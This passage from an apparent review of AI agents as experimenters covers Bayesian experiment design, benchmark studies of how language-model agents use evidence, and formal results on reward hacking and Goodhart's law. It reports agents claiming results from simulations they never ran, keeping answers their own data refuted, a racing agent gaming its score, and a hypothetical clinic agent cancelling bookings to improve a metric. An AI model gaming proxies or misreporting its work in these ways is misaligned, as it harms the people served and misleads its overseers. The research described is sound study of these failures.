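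Over ten weeks, trying vouchers first gives an expected total of 55.5, compared with 50 for reminders alone. Over four weeks the two are almost equal, at 20.1 and 20, and over three weeks trying vouchers first gives a lower expected total. The rule that ends the loop therefore affects how much an agent explores. If the clinic judged its agent on three weeks of results, the agent would have no reason to try vouchers, even if the clinic expected to face the same problem for years.

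An agent that plans to maximise its total over ten weeks will explore even without a special drive towards curiosity, because what it learns improves its later choices. Its first week's figures will probably look poor, and a manager who saw only those figures could not tell a sensible experiment from a mistake. But the manager could ask the agent beforehand what it expects to learn and what it would do differently as a result.

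### When the assumptions are wrong

The ideal assumes that the true hypothesis is on the agent's list. Suppose it isn't, because half the patients forget and the other half cannot travel. Reminders will then succeed about half the time. If the agent sends 100 reminders and 53 patients come, successes outnumber failures by six. Each of those six extra successes multiplies the odds that patients forget by four, so the odds reach 4,096 to 1 and the agent is 99.98% sure. An agent at another clinic with the same mix of patients might see 47 successes and become equally sure that patients cannot travel.

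Both agents have applied Bayes' rule correctly. The rule divides belief among the listed hypotheses, and the result doesn't show whether all of them fit badly. A separate check would reveal the problem, because if every patient were forgetful, about 80 of the 100 should have come. The agent is unlikely to find the error by choosing more experiments, though. Filbry and colleagues note that an agent calculates expected information gain from its current beliefs, so errors in those beliefs affect which experiments it chooses. When the agent is 99.98% certain, the expected gain from any experiment on the two listed causes is less than a hundredth of a bit.

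A longer list of hypotheses helps, as long as the agent gives none of them a probability of zero, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. In 2000 Marcus Hutter took this approach to its limit with AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could produce and gives simpler programs more weight.

The ideal also assumes that the agent knows the likelihoods. Suppose patients who cannot afford the fare are embarrassed to admit it, so 60% of them say in the survey that they forgot, instead of the 10% the agent assumed. The survey would then gain only 0.09 bits and be worth 0.7 missed appointments, half as much as the trial reminder. The agent would still choose the survey, because by its own figures the survey looks better on both measures. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that, with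 a wrong model, expected information gain can favour experiments that look highly informative but turn out not to be.

Researchers have proposed ways to plan for such errors. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, introduce one measure of how well an experiment works when the model is wrong and another of how well it can detect the error. In the clinic, an experiment that could detect an error might be an open question, such as "What would make it easier for you to come?", which allows answers that the agent had not listed. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* instead treats the choice as a game against an imagined opponent who may distort the model up to a fixed limit, and picks the experiment that does best under the worst distortion. Someone still has to set that limit by deciding in advance how wrong the model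 could be.

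## How well do today's agents use the evidence they gather?

Current agents can follow Bayes' rule closely when they are given the hypotheses and the likelihoods, but they do much worse when they have to work out what each hypothesis predicts, as a researcher usually must.

### When the hypotheses are given

Filbry and colleagues tested the easier case with ProteinWorld, a simulated laboratory in which an agent has to identify a protein. Each world contains eight possible proteins and six kinds of experiment, all with invented names so that the model cannot rely on memory. The prompt contains the prior and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods. After each experiment, the model states its belief in every protein, and a program calculates the correct posterior from the same results. They measure the gap between the two by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

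KL = Σ p(θ) log₂ [p(θ) / q(θ)]

Here p is the correct posterior, q is the model's belief, and the divergence is 0 when they are equal. In the clinic, one successful trial reminder should leave the agent 80% sure that patients forget. An agent that counts the trial twice and becomes 94% sure has a divergence of 0.17 bits, while one that becomes 99.9% sure has a divergence of 1.27 bits. Filbry and colleagues chose this measure because it heavily penalises an agent for ruling out a hypothesis that the evidence still supports.

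Five models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, and after a few experiments their beliefs were far from the correct ones. By the end, they gave the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. The newer models often picked the right protein as the most likely but gave it too much or too little probability.

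Three of the five models could also reason before answering, and with reasoning on, their divergence fell almost to zero. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, matched the program throughout. Most of the remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

In a harder version, no formula gives the likelihoods, so the agent has to estimate them by simulation. Models identified the need for simulation without being told, but some reported results from simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model Filbry and colleagues tested with a tool for running code, wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

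Models were less reliable when nobody gave them a list of hypotheses. In a game of twenty questions about animals, reasoning helped every model that could use it, but even the best model's beliefs stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for only about ten questions. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, most models gave probabilities that allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. In a single conversation, this happened in 10% of scenarios for Gemini and in one of 30 for Gemma. An agent that works for weeks and restarts from summaries may therefore be less coherent than these single-conversation results suggest.

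### Fixing a fault without finding it

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues gave agents a more open problem in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026). They used simulated organisms from an environment they describe in *LUCA* (2026). Each organism has twenty genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals, and three traits the agent can measure. One hidden fault makes at least one trait abnormal: either a gene is stuck at high or low activity, or a signal is permanently on.

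The agent has a budget of 31 experiments, enough to try every gene once with a few to spare. In each experiment it can raise, lower or block genes, or switch on signals, and then measure the traits. It must name the fault before testing a treatment, so it cannot find a treatment that works and then choose a diagnosis to fit.

All seven models were better at treating the organisms than at diagnosing them. These are the average scores on 20 organisms of medium difficulty:

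| Model | Restored healthy traits | Named the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |

The scores are imprecise because there were so few organisms. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's diagnoses runs from about 31% to 79%, and the weakest models' intervals for treatment and diagnosis overlap. Doing nothing scored 15% on treatment because some traits were so close to the healthy range that measurement noise could move them into it.

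Because genes affect one another, a treatment can work without correcting the fault. For example, if a faulty gene makes a second gene too active, suppressing the second gene may restore the traits while the fault remains.

Too few experiments do not fully explain why the agents failed to diagnose faults. Gogleva and colleagues compared each model's longer and shorter investigations across all 60 organisms in the study, and the longer ones led to a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the shorter ones. The problem was also usually solvable. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the initial measurements and the available experiments were enough to distinguish the true fault from every other.

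The agents chose helpful experiments only slightly more often than chance. In 43 organisms, the initial measurements fitted both the true fault and at least one other, and an experiment could tell them apart. Agents chose such experiments 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choice. In 91% of these investigations, they ran at least one such experiment before giving a diagnosis, and typically ran another 16 experiments after the first. Even with that evidence, they named the right fault in only 30% of the investigations where they ran one.

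In one investigation, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to the value expected from the true fault than to the value expected if G008 were at fault. The agent ran 14 more experiments, still named G008 as the fault, and then found a treatment that worked. After its diagnosis was locked, the agent also ran an experiment that clearly refuted the diagnosis. A trait that should have measured 0.79 if G008 were at fault measured 0.60.

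The 91% figure probably overstates how much evidence the agents could use. An experiment counts if it separates the true fault from at least one rival, but ambiguous organisms had 2.3 rivals on average. Gogleva and colleagues also used the complete network, which the agents could not see, to identify the useful experiments. They ran a simple program that tested every gene systematically. It was given the general formula for how genes interact, but not the connections. It predicted the results of new experiments with 93% accuracy but scored only 10% on diagnosis. So diagnosis was hard for more than just language models, and we don't know how well an ideal agent would have done.

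### Finding the step that fails

Gogleva and colleagues wanted to find out where the reasoning went wrong. They took one record for each of the 43 organisms, nearly all from Opus 4.6, and cut it off just before the diagnosis. They then asked all seven models about the same evidence, with varying amounts of help.

| What the model receives | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|
| One result, two possible faults, and what each predicts | 97–100% |
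| The full record, two possible faults, and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The full record alone | 37–77% |
| Its own investigation | 9–58% |

Models could read a decisive result correctly and find it in a long record. When Gogleva and colleagues gave them a working hypothesis and then a result that contradicted it, they nearly always revised it. Accuracy fell sharply in the third row, where the models had to predict for themselves what each fault would do. Guessing between two faults would give 50% accuracy, so the weakest models, at 51% and 53%, may have gained almost nothing from the record.

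This largely explains why the same kind of system can do so well in ProteinWorld, where the prompt supplied everything needed to calculate the likelihoods. In the simulated organisms, the agent first had to build a model of the network from its experiments.

Prediction is only part of the explanation. Qwen 3.5 scored 53% when it had to choose between two faults but 77% when it had to name the fault without being given candidates, even though the second task should be harder. The quality of the experiments also mattered. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of these organisms from its own investigations and 37% from the other models' records.

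The models also had trouble recognising inconclusive results. In 43 further questions, the two possible faults would produce almost the same measurement, so the right answer was that the result could not distinguish between them. Models gave that answer only 30–53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually chose the fault whose predicted measurement was slightly closer to the result. When they already had a working hypothesis, they abandoned it after such a result in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases.

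Agents diagnosed the fault 71% of the time when they had both raised and lowered the activity of the true cause, compared with 4% when they had tested it in only one direction. No agent named a cause it had not tested. Testing in both directions may make the evidence easier to interpret, since a gene stuck high should respond differently to being raised than to being lowered. But agents that already suspect the right gene may also test it more thoroughly, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by making agents test randomly chosen genes in both directions.

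### When the agent already knows the answer

The genes in these simulated organisms have invented names, but a model that analyses real data has often read about the subject before. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether agents answer from the data or from what they already know. They used 18 multiple-choice questions, such as which gene identifies a certain type of cell, about datasets of gene activity in individual cells.

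For each question, they made edited copies of the data. One copy shuffled the rows and changed the labels without affecting the answer. Another removed the evidence for the answer, for instance by deleting the gene in question. A third reversed the evidence, so that the data supported a different option. They checked every edit with a statistic that they had chosen in advance. An agent earned credit for an evidence-grounded answer only if it met three conditions:

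1. It answered correctly on the original data.
2. It changed its answer, or reported that the data could not settle the question, when the evidence was gone.
3. It chose the newly supported option when the evidence was reversed.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
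| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% with the data, 83% without it and 41% on the stricter measure. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset but still answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

Multiple-choice questions encourage that behaviour, because an agent that has lost the evidence for one option can still rule out the others. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, Claude agents chose the old answer less than half as often after the evidence was gone, and their accuracy on intact data did not change.

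The case for following reversed evidence is less clear, because Bayes' rule allows a strong prior to outweigh a few surprising results. If the clinic's agent had begun 99% sure that patients forget, three failed reminders should still leave it 61% sure. A biologist whose data contradict a well-established marker gene might reasonably suspect a labelling error. Zhang and Li reply that in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, compared with 61% of all reversals. So justified suspicion of the data probably explains only part of the result.

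The study's strongest evidence comes from ten questions with the gene names replaced by meaningless codes. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% with real names to 27% with codes, close to guessing. With data, their accuracy barely changed, so they could do the analysis without the names. The codes also made the agents more likely to follow reversed evidence, which they did in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

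Gogleva and colleagues also tried real human gene names in the simulated organisms, and the names made no measurable difference. This is consistent with Zhang and Li's result, because the simulated networks are invented, so knowing the real genes would not reveal the fault. Prior knowledge seems to interfere mainly when it supplies a ready answer.

### How often agents ignore a result

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. Some tasks mostly involved following a procedure, such as simulating molecules, while others required the agent to identify unknown ions or infer a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, in one of two simple harnesses.

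Ríos-García and colleagues examined the agents' reasoning in a sample of 626 records. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the models they tested, labelled each hypothesis, test, result and judgment, and drew links between them. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered a result and did not use it. In 26%, it revised a hypothesis because evidence contradicted it, and in 7% it used several independent tests to evaluate one hypothesis.

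For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared a simulated spectrum of a possible molecule with the measured one. The simulation showed six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but still submitted isopropyl ester as its answer.

The 68% is the share of records with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The labelling model had to treat every tool output as evidence, including routine lists of files, and to omit a link whenever it was unsure. Both instructions raise the count. The rate ranged from 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses to 82% in tasks that mostly involved following a procedure. Experts who checked 25 records agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but the 68% depends on links that the model did not draw.

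It is also unclear how high the 26% should be, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The three models' individual rates are uncertain because a table in the paper's appendix gives 41% for Claude, 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B, but the accompanying text gives 4% for Claude.

In a separate experiment that doesn't depend on these labels, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through the record of an earlier run. In a routine task, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results. When agents had to identify ions or molecules, they improved only if they inherited almost the whole solution. If they inherited the late steps of a failed run, they succeeded at most 12% of the time. An agent that picks up a mistaken line of reasoning, whether from another agent or its own notes, may struggle to abandon it.

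### Newer models, better harnesses and stated doubts

The models' ages explain some of the disagreement between these results. GPT-4o did worst at diagnosing the simulated organisms, and Opus 4.6, one of the newest models in that comparison, did best. But Zhang and Li tested much newer models, and two of the three that answered all or nearly all questions correctly, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had the lowest evidence-grounded scores. This may be chance, since they compared only a handful of agents, but one would also expect it if models that know more need the data less.

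Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that changing the harness will not fix these failures. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%. But the two harnesses they tested were similar, and neither included forward planning, summaries of its records or multiple agents. Filbry and colleagues found that giving Gemini a tool for running code brought it close to the correct posterior on a problem it had previously failed. The 1.5% figure is weak evidence about harnesses that supply a missing ability, such as one that makes the agent calculate what each hypothesis predicts.

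The agents sometimes gave a wrong answer but acknowledged that the data did not fully support it. After Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, agents that followed it claimed full support from the data in 84% of runs, compared with 13% for agents that kept the old answer. A harness could stop an agent from acting on a conclusion that the agent itself reports as unsupported. It could also require the agent to try to refute its hypothesis before acting, a standard discussed later.

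### The A-Lab dispute

People disagreed over automated readings of evidence before language models ran many experiments. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, described the A-Lab, in which robots made powders and software planned the recipes and interpreted the results. They reported that in 17 days the lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

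The software identified each product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and the software looks for a known or predicted structure that fits. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed the software's conclusions, finding that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In a disordered compound, elements that would each have their own positions in the ordered version share positions at random. The two versions can give similar patterns, so if the software considers only the ordered one, it may report a good match to the wrong material, much as the clinic's agent became certain of one cause when its list omitted the true mixture.

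The A-Lab team acknowledged the concerns about both identification and novelty in a 2026 *Author Correction*. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials". According to an online summary of the correction, the team reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four as inconclusive. According to the same summary, "novel" now means new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The two teams still appear to disagree about how many materials the laboratory identified correctly.

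### What a success score can't show

Gogleva and colleagues could see the gap between success at treatment and success at diagnosis because they had created the faults and scored both. Most people who give an agent a task score only the result. An agent rewarded for restoring healthy traits gains nothing from naming the right gene unless the diagnosis helps it find a treatment.

Reading the same run more carefully does not fully solve this. Zhang and Li give a short proof. Two agents can take identical steps and give the same correct answer on one dataset, even though only one of them would change its answer if the data changed. Any score based on that run alone must be the same for both. To tell them apart, someone has to change the evidence and run them again.

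Even when an agent follows the data, an evaluator can give a higher score to one that does not. Zhang and Li had language-model judges score runs on reversed data one at a time. Each judge read the question, a condensed record of the run and the benchmark's original answer, which the reversed data no longer supported. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, a run that followed the data had only about a 12% chance of outscoring one that did not, counting a tie as half. When Zhang and Li asked judges to grade whether the answer followed from the data, that chance rose above 70%.

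Scoring only the treatment can also go wrong. The first version of the program that Gogleva and colleagues used to score treatments gave credit for every healthy trait, including those healthy from the start. If only one of an organism's three traits was abnormal, an agent could do nothing and score two-thirds. Gogleva and colleagues corrected the program and the scores after a reviewer noticed the problem.

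The clinic could face the same problem without any cancelled appointments. Suppose its agent decides that patients cannot afford the fare and sends them vouchers by text message. Attendance rises, but only because the message reminds patients of their appointments. The agent's score improves, and the clinic keeps paying for unnecessary vouchers. To discover the mistake, the agent would have to send some patients the same message without a voucher.

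## Why does an almost correct objective lead to bad results?

Suppose the clinic's agent finds 30 risky bookings for next month. If it does nothing, 12 of these patients will miss their appointments and 18 will come. If the problem is forgetting, reminders will bring in 10 of the 12. The agent can also cancel all 30 bookings, in which case the record will show no missed appointments, but none of the patients will be seen.

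| What the agent does | Fall in recorded misses | Change in patients seen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sends reminders | 10 | +10 |
| Cancels all 30 bookings | 12 | −18 |

Most of the improvement in the count of missed appointments also helps patients, since each of the first 10 points means one more patient is seen. If the agent then cancels the bookings as well, it gains 2 more points, but 28 patients lose appointments they would have kept.

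Each cancellation widens the gap between the two columns by one. If the patient would have stayed away, the count improves but the doctor sees no more patients. If the patient would have come, the count stays the same and the doctor sees one fewer patient. Thirty cancellations therefore produce a gap of 30, from +12 to −18.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the common summary: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This warning is useful, but it doesn't specify which measures fail, how badly, or after how much optimisation.

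### When could a better score mean a worse result?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, or with what probability. A proxy is hackable if the agent could switch from some policy π to another policy π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

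where J₁ is the expected total reward according to the proxy and J₂ is the expected total according to the true objective. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Switching from reminders to cancellations is such a change.

A proxy can avoid this trivially, by giving every policy the same score or by ranking all policies exactly as the true objective does. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any useful proxy between these two extremes also avoids it.

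Suppose a robot cleans a house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. If the proxy gives points only for the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it, because raising the proxy score then never lowers the owner's score. This proxy is no longer safe if the robot can clean a room on only some of its rounds. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on half of its rounds averages 0.5 points on the proxy and 1.5 on the owner's score. If it switches to cleaning only the attic on every round, its proxy score rises to 1 and the owner's score falls to 1.

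Their main theorem shows that this problem is general. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, only if it is constant or ranks every policy as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, and the agent can change those frequencies slightly in every direction, then some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help, because that set still allows such changes.

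The result changes when the agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues claimed that in this case a useful unhackable proxy always exists if at least two policies differ in how often they take some action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one line. With only two policies, the frequencies always lie on one line, and a proxy that distinguishes between the policies can only agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

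The definition is deliberately strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if no training process would ever find the harmful change, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) sets a lower standard for a proxy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as current practice, and hacking occurs only if the optimised agent does worse than that policy. Suppose the clinic's agent sends reminders and then cancels 5 of the 30 bookings at random. About 23 patients will come, fewer than the 28 it could have achieved but more than the original 18, so this would not be hacking under the second definition. Cancelling all 30 would be hacking under both definitions.

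### What happens to the things an objective omits?

The clinic's instruction covers missed appointments but not patients seen. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied such omissions using a model where people value several attributes of the world, the agent's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

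If the agent settles in a state that maximizes its objective, every attribute that the objective omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could reduce that attribute a little, use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes, and score higher. The agent doesn't need to be hostile to what it reduces, since any resource spent there could raise its score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero and the system begins with plenty of diversity and well-being, it might take this path:

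| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers chose attributes that made sense in the starting state, where revenue and engagement were scarce and a little more of either was worth a small loss elsewhere. At the midpoint, true utility is as high as the constraint allows. The proxy's value keeps rising after that, but by the end people are worse off than when they started.

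The theorem about severe harm needs two further conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute becomes less valuable or takes more resources to increase as the agent adds more of it, under some technical assumptions. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Fully optimising the proxy can then push utility below any given level, whatever method the agent uses. If the omitted attribute has a minimum, the loss may be limited. With these 30 bookings, the clinic can lose at most 18 of the visits that would have taken place anyway.

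One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to make the agent hold constant every attribute that the objective doesn't mention. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a true gain, because nothing else has changed. The clinic, for example, could require the agent to leave the number of available appointments unchanged. In general, though, someone must work out how to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

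The other remedy is to let a person step in at regular intervals to revise the objective or switch the agent off. This guarantees nothing if the agent might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. But if the agent is efficient, meaning that it gives up omitted attributes only as far as its gains require, the person can name the attributes that matter most at present, let the agent make a small improvement, and choose again. Each step helps as long as the agent changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. In the recommendation example, the person would stop at the midpoint, where all four attributes matter equally.

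Combining the remedies works even better. If the person repeatedly names the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the agent holds the others constant, the process converges on the best possible state. The proof assumes that the person always knows which attributes those are.

### The boat that never finished

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's score as the reward. Human players understand that the goal is to finish ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect progress in the race.

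The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. According to OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, it still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

Giving points for targets is a reasonable way to encourage a boat to follow the course if each target gives points only once. Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers cannot assess a reward function by itself, because the environment determines which behaviour scores well. If the targets had not reappeared, or if there had been no lagoon, the same scoring rule might have produced a boat that raced.

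*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about a similar mistake. In its example, the proxy is correct everywhere except at one intermediate state, which is a useful step towards the goal. There, the proxy gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives 100 points and takes 50 steps each time. Pursuing the goal earns an average of 2 points per step, while waiting at the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that maximises its average reward will stay at the intermediate state, because it can collect the small mistaken reward on every step.

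### How much of a high score is real?

Statistics gives a gentler account of Goodhart's law, in which a high score exaggerates what the agent has achieved but still means something.

Suppose the agent can draft many plans for improving attendance. Let V be the true value of a plan, the number of extra patients seen compared with the average plan. The proxy gives the plan a score U = V + X, where X is an error. Assume V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ²ᵥ and σ²ₓ. What true value should the clinic expect from a plan with a score of u?

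To find out, split the true value into a part proportional to the score and a remainder:

V = kU + W

Choose k so that the remainder W has no correlation with the score, which requires

Cov(V, U) − k Var(U) = 0

Since the error is independent of the true value, Cov(V, U) = σ²ᵥ and Var(U) = σ²ᵥ + σ²ₓ. Therefore

k = σ²ᵥ / (σ²ᵥ + σ²ₓ)

Normal variables of this kind that have no correlation are also independent, so W averages zero whatever the score. The expected true value is then

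E[V | U = u] = ku

Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 4 patients and the errors a standard deviation of 3. Then k = 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64. A plan that scores 10 above average should deliver 6.4 extra patients, and the other 3.6 points are error. k is also the square of the correlation between score and true value, so the correlation here is 0.8.

A plan that scores 20 should deliver 12.8 extra patients. The expected shortfall grows with the score, but so does the expected benefit, so the agent should still choose the plan that scores highest. Noise in repeated trials can inflate the best result in the same way, as the next section explains. This model cannot produce the clinic's losses because it assumes that error and true value are independent. At the clinic, cancelling a booking increases the error and, if the patient would have come, also reduces the true value.

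### When one large error decides the choice

The fraction stays constant only if large errors are very rare. Suppose instead that one plan in a thousand triggers a recording fault that adds 100 to its score. A plan without the fault almost never scores above 50, which is ten standard deviations above average. If the clinic accepts only plans that score above 50, nearly all of them will have the fault, and their average true value will be about zero.

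Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of the plans that pass returns to the overall average. The selected plan is then no better or worse, on average, than a random one.

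Developers often try to limit the harm from errors in the reward by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They usually measure this distance by KL divergence, which we used earlier to measure how far an agent's beliefs were from the correct ones. Kwa and colleagues show that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while moving almost no distance from its original behaviour and gaining no true value.

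Suppose, for example, that the original model has a 1 in t³ chance of scoring above any large number t. If training raises the chance of scoring above 1,000 to 0.5%, the average score rises by more than 5, and the divergence from the original model is about 0.07 (using natural logarithms). If training instead raises the chance of scoring above a million to 5 in a million, the average rises by at least as much, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. Behaviour this rare adds little to the penalty, but its scores are large enough to dominate the average.

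Light-tailed errors are much less harmful. If they are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues warn that independence is essential. In their counterexample, the true value has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is right on average at every true value and errs only for mediocre outcomes, those with true values between −1 and 1. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from these outcomes, so expected true value stops rising however high the score. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because outcomes at the top of the range need slightly smaller errors to reach a given high score.

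They also examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a response. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models would score exceptionally high, but the best text they found was so improbable that using it even 1% of the time would cause a large divergence and raise the score by only a few hundredths of a point. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out extreme errors elsewhere.

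### True reward that rises and then falls

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments and measured the true reward. Some proxies gave the wrong weights to the right considerations, such as commuting time and acceleration in traffic. Others measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the area that mattered. True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell when the agents' behaviour changed suddenly as they became more capable, so testing a weaker agent might have given no warning.

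In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people, because measuring human preferences thousands of times would have been expensive. They trained proxy reward models on its judgments, optimised language models' answers against those proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. They tried both reinforcement learning and generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With either method, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

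For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in the gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). If the formula continued to hold, the whole gain would be gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause this fall, so it needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is that error and true value are not independent. Text that exploits a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike, much as cancelling a booking makes the count look better but harms a patient. They acknowledge that the reward models in the earlier study may instead have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

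Some training methods adjust a language model directly on people's preferences, without training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Quality therefore still rises and then falls without a separate reward model. Another simple curve fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than this pattern.

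Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one should optimise with a given amount of data. In their model, the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons between answers used to train the proxy, and K is the permitted KL divergence. The smaller of the two terms limits how much the model can improve. A model cannot improve much if it stays close to its original behaviour, or if the proxy is trained on only a few comparisons, because these contain information about only a few possible answers. In this theoretical model, the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing that number from a thousand to a million raises the limit on improvement by only about 40%.

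The experiments tested the formula with a large gold model, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97–99% of the variation. The proof gives more support for a ceiling on the gain from optimisation than for a later fall. In the example used to show that the ceiling can be reached, further optimisation adds no benefit but does not undo the earlier gain. As in the 2022 study, the experiments are limited because the gold model is only a stand-in for people.

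### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the stronger claim that reward hacking is structurally inevitable for any optimised agent under a finite evaluation system. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also call it an "inevitable consequence" of compressing human values into simple scores, though they present their general explanation as a hypothesis.

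Wang and Huang assume that the quality of work has several dimensions, that the evaluator covers only some of them, and that the agent responds to the evaluation and has limited resources. From these assumptions, which seem hard to deny, they prove that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluator leaves out. The core idea comes from economics, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort towards tasks their employer can measure.

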